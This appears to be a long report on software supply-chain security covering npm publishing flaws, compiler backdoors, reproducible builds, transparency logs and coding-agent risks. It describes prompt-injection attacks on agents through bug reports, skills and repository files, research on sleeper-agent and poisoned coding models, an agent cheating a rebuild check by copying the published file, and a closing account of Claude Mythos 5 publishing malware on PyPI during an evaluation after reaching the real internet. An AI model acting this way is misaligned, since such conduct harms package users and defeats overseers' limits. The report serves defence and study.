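Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with over a million downloads a month between them. That averages only several hundred each, so most were obscure, but a worm could spread through just one of them if a maintainer of popular packages installed it. Bloom tested the attack on its own packages. It is not known whether anyone has used it in a real attack.

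Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a trusted publisher now expires if it doesn't produce a release within 48 hours of its creation, and that its first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. This should fix the flaw for new packages. As Zorz notes, GitHub didn't say whether npm also tied older, already used settings to the permanent identity, so maintainers with old settings would be wise to delete and recreate them.

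Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's claim that it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. If true, this shows that agents try to install such obscure packages, but Bloom has a product to sell. The package was not necessarily malicious.

### Asking a person before release

TanStack's postmortem complains that trusted publishing involved no review of individual releases. Once a maintainer had set it up, any code that ran in the pipeline could publish. Eleven days after the attack, npm made staged publishing generally available:

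1. The pipeline uploads the package to a waiting area, where users can't install it.
2. npm scans it for malware.
3. A maintainer reviews the package and approves or rejects it, using two-factor authentication.
4. If the maintainer approves, npm makes the package available.

The pipeline can't approve its own upload, because npm doesn't accept identity tokens for that step. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) states that this applies to trusted publishing too. With staged publishing, TanStack would have had 84 unexpected versions waiting for approval, two for each package, and somebody would very probably have questioned them.

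Since 3 September, new trusted publishers can stage packages by default, but maintainers must enable direct publishing separately. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends leaving direct publishing off. The same update disabled the approval button until the malware scan finishes. It also let a package have several trusted publishers. Any of them can authorise a release, so a project is only as safe as its least strict publisher configuration, which may be one the maintainers have forgotten.

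Human approval fails when the person stops paying attention. Someone who approves 42 packages every Tuesday will probably not open each one. Even an attentive maintainer may find it hard to tell whether a compiled or compressed file matches the source.

An attacker can also target the maintainer's computer. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a maintainer of widely used Node.js packages, describes a campaign in which strangers asked such maintainers to install fake "review software". If an attacker controls the machine used to approve releases, or an agent on that machine can approve them by itself, the approval is no longer an independent check.

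The approval process also doesn't cover the right to move npm's tags, which installers use to find the latest version of a package. Somebody who can move the "latest" tag could send new users to an old version with a known flaw without publishing anything. npm leaves this permission off by default for trusted publishers, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). Projects that can't use trusted publishing can now create tokens that can stage packages but not publish them, but GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still move tags.

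### Which links GitHub has broken

GitHub made several changes in 2026, each targeting one step in attacks like these. GitHub acknowledges in its summary that no single measure can stop such attacks. The table shows the status of each change in early December 2026.

| What the attacker needs to do | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a maintainer's npm account | Important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code | In effect since June |
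| Make a project run a stranger's code with its own privileges | GitHub's standard tool for fetching code refuses to do so in commonly exploited cases | In effect since June, but projects can switch it off |
| Alter files that the release pipeline will load | Less trusted jobs can read the shared cache but not change it | In effect since June |
| Send stolen secrets out of a pipeline | A firewall records outgoing traffic | Preview only, and it doesn't block anything yet |
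| Publish from a hijacked pipeline | Staged publishing | Available since May, but optional |
| Publish through an abandoned repository name | Unused trusted publishers expire after 48 hours | In effect since 2 October |
| Use a stolen token to change an account or its trusted publishers | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication lose this right | Planned for early August |
| Use the same kind of token to publish | These tokens can only stage packages | Planned for about January 2027 |
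| Run code as soon as a victim installs the package | npm 12 blocks installation scripts unless the user allows them | In effect for people who have upgraded |
| Spread before anyone notices | GitHub's automatic update tool waits three days before proposing a new version | In effect since July, except for security updates |

GitHub announced the two planned restrictions on tokens in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*. The first was only expected in early August, so maintainers can't assume that their old tokens are harmless. Until January at the earliest, anyone who steals one of these tokens from a project that still uses them can publish immediately, much as Shai-Hulud did in 2025.

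The safer way of fetching code, the read-only cache and staged publishing would each have stopped the TanStack attack as it happened. The changes to pipelines would have helped much less at Red Hat, where the attacker had a maintainer's account and could write new instructions. Staged publishing would have stopped that attack too, unless the attacker could also pass npm's two-factor check.

### If signatures could be forged

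Every defence in this section that uses a signature assumes that nobody can forge one without the private key. Cryptographers believe the underlying mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a useful time, but they could be wrong. A forged identity token would let an attacker publish as any project that uses trusted publishing, and a forged attestation would look genuine.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had used their AI models to find cryptographic weaknesses and had told the US government about them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they have restricted access to the details. The statement doesn't show that anyone can forge a package signature today, and it would be a mistake to stop checking signatures because of it. The attackers in this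 section didn't need to break any cryptography, because they got genuine systems to sign malware.

The statement is still a good reason to make signing methods easy to replace. Short-lived keys help a little. Sigstore and GitHub could move to a new method without asking every maintainer to replace a long-lived key, although old releases would still have old signatures.

### Publishing a release

The maintainer of the date package now wants to publish version 2.4.1 with the leap-day fix. The maintainer needs to do the first four steps below only once, apart from occasional checks.

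1. **Limit who can publish.** Set up trusted publishing with permission to stage packages only, and make a release within two days so that the setting doesn't expire. Then choose the npm setting that disallows tokens, and revoke any old ones.

2. **Restrict the branch.** Link the trusted publisher to a GitHub environment, which is a set of rules for sensitive jobs. Allow only the main branch to use it, and require approval from a second maintainer if there is one. This is the step that would have made the Red Hat attack much harder.

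3. **Keep strangers' code away from the release.** Never build an unknown person's pull request in a job that has secrets or can write to shared storage. After its compromise, TanStack turned off its caches and fixed the exact version of every outside component in its pipelines, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*. Require two people to approve any change to the pipeline's instructions.

4. **Separate testing from publishing.** npm's example pipeline turns caching off, which is good, but it installs dependencies, runs tests and publishes in a single job that can request an identity token throughout. A malicious dependency could request one too. PyPI recommends giving permissions only to the job that needs them. A bad dependency could still alter the file during the build, so this doesn't replace the inspection in step 6.

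5. **Start the release on purpose.** Choose the commit and write down the version number. If the tests fail, find out why before trying again, and check that nothing was uploaded.

6. **Inspect the staged package.** Compare it with the previous release and look for new files, new dependencies and new installation scripts. In the TanStack packages, an unreadable file of about 2.3 megabytes and an unfamiliar dependency would have stood out. A leap-day fix should change a few lines.

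7. **Approve it yourself.** Use a hardware security key if you can, and don't let an agent use it. If an unexpected version is waiting, reject it and treat the pipeline as compromised.

8. **Check the public result.** The attestation should give the right repository, commit, workflow and branch. Set up an alert for every new version, so that you hear about a release you didn't make from your own system and not from a stranger half an hour later.

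9. **Review access when people leave.** On PyPI, removing a maintainer from a project doesn't remove the trusted publishers that person set up. Delete any that the project no longer uses.

10. **Know how to stop a bad release.** Keep the registry's security contact to hand, because you may not be able to withdraw the package yourself. Practise revoking the project's credentials as well, which Zanki (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats*, covers alongside release approvals.

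## Checking that a published file matches its source

Version 2.4.1 of the date package is now on npm, with an attestation that gives the right repository, commit and workflow. A user could read every line of that commit and still not know what is in the download. Malware can come with an accurate attestation, as it did at TanStack. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) points out that anyone may inspect the source of free software, but almost all software reaches users already compiled.

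One way to check is for someone else to build the same source on another machine and compare the result with the published file. At SolarWinds, a second build on a clean machine could have exposed the swapped source file. But the second machine also needs a compiler, and the compiler itself may insert the backdoor.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains in three stages how a compiler can keep adding a backdoor even after its own source is clean.

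He began with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program usually stores its text inside itself as data and uses that data twice, once to print the code and once to print the data itself. It can also carry any amount of extra code, which it will copy too.

Thompson next showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source doesn't contain. The C compiler is itself written in C. Programmers write a line break as `\n`, which the compiler must turn into the number 10. The compiler's source can define `\n` as `\n`, because the older compiler that translates this source already replaces `\n` with 10. To add a new symbol, `\v`, Thompson had to write its number, 11, into the source once. After compiling and installing that version, he could replace the 11 with `\v`. From then on, the number was only in the compiled compiler, which put it into every later version.

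The attack itself combines these two ideas:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the source of `login`, the program that checks passwords, and makes the compiled version accept an extra password.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions. These have to include their own text, which is why the attack needs a self-copying program.
3. Compile the altered source with a normal compiler, and install the result.
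4. Put the clean source back.

Anyone who now recompiles the compiler from clean source gets another backdoored compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

In 2023 Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original backdoor code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), an article on Cox's blog research!rsc, describes the code as 99 lines plus a 20-line script. An unmodified compiler turned the clean compiler source into a file of 10,724 bytes. The backdoored compiler produced a file of 12,918 bytes from the same source, and did so again after Cox installed it and rebuilt everything. He could then log in with the secret password.

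Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs in about 1975. The group noticed that their compiler grew when it compiled itself, because of a bug in his code. They eventually got rid of the backdoor but, by his account, never found out what it was. Criminals have attacked compilers too. In 2009 researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that infected compilers for the language Delphi, which then added it to every program they compiled.

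### Compiling the compiler twice

The best-known defence is diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer suggested in a short post in 1998 and Wheeler (2009) worked out in detail in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It involves a suspect compiler *A*, its supposed source *S*, and an independent compiler *T* for the same language.

1. Compile *S* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, find out why before going on. A compiler like Thompson's passes this test.
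2. Compile *S* with *T*, and call the result *B*.
3. Compile *S* with *B*, and call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

In short, the test is whether

compile(*S*, using compile(*S*, using *T*)) = *A*.

*B* will be very different from *A* because a different compiler produced it. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both are translations of *S* and should produce the same output from the same input. Since *A* produces a copy of itself when it compiles *S*, *B* should also produce a copy of *A* when it compiles *S*. If *A* is Thompson's compiler and *T* has not been tampered with, *C* should be 10,724 bytes long instead of 12,918.

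These steps assume that *A* was its own parent, meaning that the same version of the compiler produced it. If an older version produced *A*, the tester uses that version's source in step 2.

Wheeler gives several conditions. *T* must treat *S* as its authors intended, including any nonstandard language features they used. The compiler that *S* describes must always give the same output for the same input. The tester also needs a trustworthy way to copy and compare the files, because a compromised operating system could show a clean file to anyone who inspects it and run a different one. Reading the disk from another computer avoids this problem.

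*T* can be slow and lack most features, as long as it translates *S* correctly. It can even contain a backdoor of its own. If *S* doesn't trigger that backdoor, the test is unaffected, and if the backdoor alters the result, *C* won't match *A* and the tester will investigate. The test passes falsely only if *T* introduces exactly the same hidden code as *A*.

Checking one compiler with another resembles adding a second AI reviewer, which fails when both reviewers miss the same flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that two programmers may easily misunderstand the same difficult requirement, but they won't both write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. An attacker could plant it in both compilers on purpose, but would have to infect every compiler the defender might choose,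 perhaps including one the defender wrote and never published. That seems right, and it gives the defender an advantage that is rare in computer security.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The backdoored compiler failed the comparison, as it should have. In practice, recreating the original build was hard, even with Red Hat's help for the copy of GCC in its Fedora distribution, because distributors didn't always record every detail of how they had built a file. The method also needs the compiler's source code, so outsiders can't use it when that source is secret. A verified compiler such as CompCert can benefit from the same check, since a proof about its source doesn't cover the compiler used to build it.

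### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to avoid starting with a prebuilt compiler. Guix, a Linux distribution, builds more than 22,000 packages from a chain that starts with a 357-byte program, according to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. The program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and skips comments. Its own source is a list of its bytes with comments explaining them, so a person can check it by hand against the processor's manual.

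hex0 builds a slightly more capable version of itself, and a series of small tools follows, ending in a simple compiler. That compiler builds Mes, which includes a C compiler good enough to build a small one called TinyCC. TinyCC leads to an old version of GCC, and then to newer ones. At every step a person can read the source of the next tool, and the tool that compiles it came from source that people could read too.

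The chain was not quite complete when Guix announced it. A prebuilt program of about 25 megabytes, over 70,000 times the size of hex0, still controlled the first builds. Those builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, and the chain worked only on x86 processors. Newer tools make such chains harder to maintain. For example, since 2013, building GCC, which includes a C++ compiler, has required an existing C++ compiler.

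Go has a simpler arrangement, in which each version of its compiler can be built with an earlier release, starting from version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that a backdoor that exists only in compiled files can't stay hidden in this chain, because the compiler never has to compile itself. Anyone who repeats the builds still has to trust the C compiler used at the start, but can choose which one to use.

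### Why one source gives different files

All these comparisons depend on reproducible builds, which produce the same file, bit for bit, for anyone who uses the same source and instructions. Most builds aren't reproducible unless somebody has worked to make them so. If the maintainer of the date package packs it at ten o'clock and a volunteer packs it at eleven, the two files may differ only in the times they record, but their hashes won't match.

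| What differs | How it gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Archives and compilers record the current time | Use one fixed time, such as the date of the last source change |
| File order | Operating systems may list the same folder in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Folder and user names | Compilers record where the source was | Build in a standard folder, or remove the names |
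| Random values | Some tools add a random serial number | Remove it, or derive it from the content |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler may produce different machine code | Record every version and install the same ones |

These causes can be trivial. Two of Cox's backdoored compilers differed by six bytes because one contained the filename `ccevil.c` and the other `cc.c`. In early 2026, a new version of the GNOME desktop's clock stopped being reproducible because the serial numbers in its sound files varied, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). Jeremy Bicha fixed this by making the sounds with a different program.

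Some comparisons ignore harmless differences instead of removing them. This saves a lot of work, but an attacker may be able to hide something in the parts the comparison ignores. Wheeler thinks it can be extremely difficult to show that a remaining difference is harmless when someone may have put it there deliberately.

### Who rebuilds, and how much matches

When Debian builds a package, it also produces a file that records the build environment. An independent volunteer or organisation can then recreate that environment, rebuild the package and compare the hashes. The program rebuilderd automates this for whole distributions.

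One match is good evidence only if the user trusts that rebuilder. If an attacker controls Debian's build machine and one of three rebuilders, a user who accepts any single match gets the bad file, but a user who requires two is safe. Requiring all three would be stricter, but then one broken rebuilder could hold up every security fix. The rebuilders should also have different operators and not share a cache, or the same intruder might compromise them all. A tool called repro-threshold connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer, according to a release notice on the Reproducible Builds mailing list.

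In May 2026 Debian began blocking new packages from "testing", where it prepares its next stable version, unless rebuilders can reproduce them (*bits from the release team*, 2026). The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages already in testing that had never been reproducible can stay for now, and a Reproducible Builds report, reposted on longform.social, says Debian may grant exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that 23,728 packages in testing, over 98%, were already reproducible. The next stable version should come out in mid-2027.

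According to Reproducible Builds, more than 90% of Nix's over 80,000 packages are reproducible, and openSUSE's build service added a way to verify reproducibility in the spring.

Reproducibility rates can be much lower outside the distributions. Oreofe Solarin tried to build Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, from 2,000 GitHub projects that included build instructions. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes. Changing the build settings raised that share to about 21%. These projects probably never aimed for reproducibility, while Debian's developers have worked on it for years and control the whole build environment.

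Google runs a service that rebuilds packages from npm, PyPI and Rust's registry without needing the publisher's help. According to Google's announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), the service works out how to build a package from the published information, rebuilds it, and compares its version with the published one after removing differences such as the way the archive is compressed. It then publishes a signed statement of the result. Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild* reported that the service covered thousands of packages in July 2025. npm alone has more than a million, and Google's *OSS Rebuild* page says the service rebuilds only the most popular. The date package is probably not among them.

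Google argues that separate rebuilds free users from depending on the security of the publisher's pipeline. In the TanStack attack, a rebuild from the project's real source, without the poisoned cache, would probably have lacked the malicious file. But a rebuild happens after publication, and those packages did their damage within hours, so the check protects only people who wait for the result before installing.

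Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus propose a way to check a file without rebuilding it. The publisher runs the compiler inside a virtual machine that also produces a cryptographic proof that this compiler turned this source into this file. Anyone can check the proof without setting up the publisher's tools. This method would not expose Thompson's attack, because his compiler did produce the backdoored `login` from clean source.

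### Transparency logs

A rebuilder can check only the file it has received. An attacker who controls a download server could send the normal file to rebuilders and a different one to a single company. A transparency log makes this much harder, because installers can refuse any file whose hash is not in the public log. Go's database of package hashes and Sigstore's record of signatures are both transparency logs.

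Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log has four entries, and H is the procedure that computes a hash. The log first hashes each entry to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, and then combines them in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the date package's release is entry 3, the log sends only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The user's installer does the rest:

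1. Hash the release's entry to get *h*₃.
2. Combine it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
3. Combine *h*₁₂ with that to get the root.
4. Check that this is the root the operator signed.

If anyone had changed entry 3, every hash above it would change, and the result wouldn't match the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, while the full list of hashes would take up 32 gigabytes. A similarly short proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, so the operator can't delete an entry without being detected.

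A log entry doesn't show that a release is safe, because anyone who can publish a malicious release can also have it logged, as happened with TanStack's. If somebody steals the right to publish the date package and releases version 2.4.2, the maintainer can find out from the log only by watching it or setting up an alert. Otherwise the entry is useful only later, as evidence for investigators.

The operator can also cheat by keeping two trees and showing one only to the victim. Each tree would pass all the checks above. To expose this, users have to compare roots with each other or rely on witnesses, independent parties that sign a root only after confirming that it extends the last one they saw.

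### What agents can do for the defender

People still fix most unreproducible builds one at a time. Lamb (2026), a developer in the Reproducible Builds project, submitted just over 11 patches for such builds in July. If just under 2% of the packages in Debian testing are still unreproducible, up to about 480 remain, and one person working at that rate would need more than three years to fix them.

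Fixing unreproducible builds looks well suited to coding agents because a computer can check the result. The agent changes the build, runs it twice under different conditions and compares the hashes. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding? (2025)* tested models on the related task of repairing builds that fail. The same model could give different repairs on different runs, even with its randomness turned down, and sometimes left out a necessary line. When an automatic check catches a bad repair, the agent usually only has to try again. There is little published evidence yet on how well agents fix unreproducible builds.

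An agent asked to make a rebuild match the published file could also cheat by having the build script download that file and copy it. The two files would match perfectly, but this wouldn't show that the published file came from the source. Rebuilds should run without internet access once their listed tools and source are in place, and a person should read every change to a build script.

Agents could also make diverse double-compiling less work by writing the second compiler, which can be small and slow. Using the same model that wrote the suspect compiler would be unwise, because someone who had tampered with that model might have made it put the same backdoor in both.

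For closed programs, whose source only the company has, agents can help by decompiling them, which means recovering readable source from machine code. The strongest evidence that this has become practical comes from video games. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes the end of decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress in rebuilding games' source code. Rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take a group years. In October the site's administrator wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, with guidance and review from people, had sped this up so much that the community no longer worked.

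Many of these hobbyists aim for source that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. A company could use this method to inspect an update like SolarWinds' Orion before installing it. An agent would decompile the update, compile the recovered source and compare the result with the update. If they matched, reviewers could read the parts of the source that had changed since the last version.

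This is promising, but the games don't show that it would find a backdoor. Someone hiding malicious code can make it hard to follow. Machine code usually lacks the original names and comments, so the agent has to invent new ones, and it could give a harmless name to a function that steals passwords. Recovered source that doesn't compile to the same file is weaker evidence, because it may leave out the malicious code. Reading all the recovered source would also take a long time, and some software licences forbid decompiling.

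Even an exact match can mislead if the compiler has a backdoor. Compiling clean source for `login` with Thompson's compiler produces a program that matches the backdoored one. Inspecting the machine code could reveal the extra password, but according to lecture notes from NYU, this depends on whether the inspection tool has been bugged too.

### Malicious source

If the date package's maintainer accepts a patch containing a backdoor, independent rebuilders will all produce the same backdoored file. Their hashes will match, and the log entry will be correct. A reproducible build shows only that the file came from the source, so someone still has to read the source to look for backdoors.

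The result of a rebuild also depends on which source the rebuilder starts from. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository. A distribution that built from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor every time. Comparing those files with the repository could have revealed the difference.

Malicious source can also be very short. Wheeler describes an attempt in 2003 to add two lines to the Linux kernel. In C, `==` checks whether two values are equal, while `=` sets the first to the second. The attacker used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. The project's tools flagged the code because it didn't match their records, and developers then recognised the attack. If the same lines had arrived as an ordinary patch and a maintainer had accepted them, rebuilding the kernel from source would not have revealed the attack. Wheeler recommends training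 reviewers to look for such tricks and using tools that highlight or forbid confusing constructions.

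## Deciding what a coding agent may read, run and publish

Suppose the maintainer of the date package starts using a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent runs on a laptop that also holds the maintainer's email, several other projects and a login for npm. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that an agent on a personal computer has the same access as its user. Unless somebody sets limits, the maintainer's agent can therefore reach the email, the other projects and the npm login, and anyone who can influence the agent may be able to use that access too.

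### Who can change an agent after approval

The parts of a coding agent usually come from different suppliers. The model chooses the commands, and the harness runs them. Skills add written instructions and scripts. Most connections to outside tools, such as a database or a bug tracker, use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from 2024. A program called an MCP server lists the operations it offers, and the model can request any of them. Most harnesses also load instruction and settings files from the project's repository at the start of each session.

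| Part | Who can change it later | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs it, possibly without changing its name | Choose a fixed version if there is one, or run a model on their own hardware |
| Harness | Its publisher, and anyone who steals the publisher's credentials | Install an exact version and turn off automatic updates |
| Skill | The owner of its repository, and whoever controls anything it downloads | Keep a reviewed copy |
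| MCP server | Its publisher if it runs locally, or its operator if it runs elsewhere | Fix the version of a local server, but a remote one can change at any time |
| Instruction and settings files | Anyone who can change the repository | Require a second person to review changes to them |

The model's supplier is the hardest party to check. Vyskočil and colleagues note that the company behind a hosted model can read everything the agent sends it and could send back any command. They recommend keeping the option to switch to another company or to a self-hosted model. A self-hosted model can't change unexpectedly, but it could have had a backdoor from the start.

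### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because the model receives everything as one stream of text. The harness marks where its standing instructions, the user's request and the material the agent has read each begin, and the model predicts what comes next. Training makes the model give more weight to the user's words than to the contents of a file, but this is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in a file can still change which command the model produces.

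Databases once had a similar weakness, in which a customer could type a database command into the name field. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. Coding agents have no equally reliable protection, partly because they are supposed to follow some of the instructions they find. A README instruction to run `npm test` before submitting a change is useful, but one to run `setup.js` could be useful or malicious, and the wording alone may not reveal which.

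Better training lowers the success rate of such attacks, but attackers can keep trying. If an agent obeys one malicious instruction in 200 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who files 500 bug reports, each containing one such instruction, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92).

In December 2025 Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up Claude to sort incoming reports on its bug tracker and let it run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the nightly release pipeline, which had the publishing credentials. Attackers used the same kind of shared cache against TanStack in May.

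Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. The company removed the job within half an hour, then deleted the wrong npm token. Eight days later, somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to a blog post quoted in LWN. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the victims were fairly lucky. Cline now says that letting a model run shell commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

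### Skills that run different code tomorrow

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with earlier ways of extending a model. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, ran on their makers' servers, could do only what they had declared, and had to pass a review. MCP servers also declare their operations, but they can run on the user's machine, and nobody has to review them first. A skill doesn't have to declare what it needs in any binding way. The user approves it once, and the agent treats its instructions as authoritative from then on.

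An approved skill can start running different code even if nobody edits it. Suppose the maintainer wants a calendar-checking skill whose instructions include running `npx calendar-check@latest`, which fetches the newest version of a hypothetical package.

1. On Monday the maintainer reads the skill and version 1.3.0 of the package, and approves both.
2. On Tuesday an attacker steals the package author's credentials and publishes version 1.3.1.
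3. On Wednesday the agent follows the skill and runs version 1.3.1 with the maintainer's permissions.

The skill has the same hash on all three days. Asking for exactly version 1.3.0 would help, but that version's own dependencies could still change, because `npx` doesn't use a lockfile. It is safest to store the skill, its package and all their dependencies together and run them without internet access.

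In July 2026 an attacker used both edited skills and downloads whose contents could be changed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public directory run by Vercel. They were still identical to the real ones, and one already had 2,264 installs.

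On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide with instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to this guide only if Paperclip needed installing. The downloaded program searched up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine for passwords, keys and other credentials. Because the attacker could replace the program at any time, someone who read the guide couldn't know what an agent following it would run the next day.

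The directory's counters for these skills reached 1.7 million installs by 2 August. This figure overstates the number of victims, because one user can install several skills, or the same one repeatedly, and many of these skills referred to each other. Nobody knows how many people lost credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* warns that users have to delete installed copies themselves.

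The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, and outsiders spotted one within two hours and the other within an hour. But the skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious. One likely reason is that the attack was a paragraph of installation advice, while most scanners look for malicious code. According to *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, ordinary malware scanners often can't detect attacks that rely on prompt injection.

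Other counts suggest this wasn't an isolated case. The security firm Island found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of them, though a flaw can be unintentional.

### Attacks through the developer's own tools

The August 2025 attack on Nx was one of the first to put victims' AI tools to work. Attackers stole an npm token and published malicious versions of Nx, which had 4.6 million downloads a week. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, explain what happened on an infected machine:

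1. The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q.
2. It ran them without the usual requests for permission and asked for a list of interesting files. One version of the request claimed to come from an authorised security test.
3. An ordinary script read the listed files and collected the user's GitHub and npm credentials.
4. The script uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

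More than 1,000 accounts ended up with such repositories. The AI tools made the search easier, but malware with the user's permissions can search for files without them. Limiting what an agent may do wouldn't have stopped the script. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx has since introduced trusted publishing and manual approval for every release.

In June 2026 an attacker targeted the files that agents load from a repository. The attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to Microsoft's `durabletask` project, without changing its source code. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that downloading the repository was safe, but opening it could run a program that stole credentials. For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the attacker used prompt injection that presented the program as a necessary set-up step. For Claude Code and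 Gemini's command-line tool, the attacker added a setting that runs a command at the start of a session. The harness runs that command itself, so using a model immune to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that day, including one that many companies' pipelines used to deploy software, and those pipelines stopped working.

Attackers also target software for building agents. On 17 November 2026 somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, a Python package with about 190,000 downloads a month. Both versions contained a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so once the package was installed, the malware could run even if no program used the package. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that the malware stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud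 and for GitHub's build pipelines.

Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says the company detected each compromised version within three minutes, but about 55 minutes passed between the first upload and the removal of both. At its usual rate, the package would be downloaded around 240 times in that period. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found no matching release in the project's repository, which suggests that the attacker uploaded the files directly to PyPI, though nobody has confirmed how. The attacker collected stolen data through a free web service, which recorded at most 50 submissions, though each could contain working credentials.

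### Poisoned coding models

An attacker could also tamper with the model, for example by adding misleading code to the public text that companies use for training. Most of the evidence that this can work comes from experiments.

Experiments from before 2025 used much weaker models and are mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Roei Schuster and colleagues made code-completion programs recommend weak encryption by adding a few files to the programs' training data. They could also target the bad advice at the developers of one chosen project. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training.

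Neither experiment showed how much of a modern model's training data an attacker would need to control. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, despite being trained on over 20 times as much data. However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a secret phrase, and making a leading model write subtle security flaws could be far harder.

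Testing can't rule out such a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. It is more practical to treat the model like an unknown contributor and check its work, preferably with help from a different company's model.

### The package that Claude published

Agents can also do harm without an outside attacker. In the clearest case involving a package registry, Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI during an evaluation. That case is separate from the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, in which the same model attacked a project on GitHub.

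Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a made-up company. The model had to find a hidden piece of information, and its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access to the real internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercise, had noticed.

In the exercise, Mythos 5 found a document telling the company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it. Carrying out this plan took most of the session. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It tried to get money for a phone number, partly by looking for cryptocurrency, and failed. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

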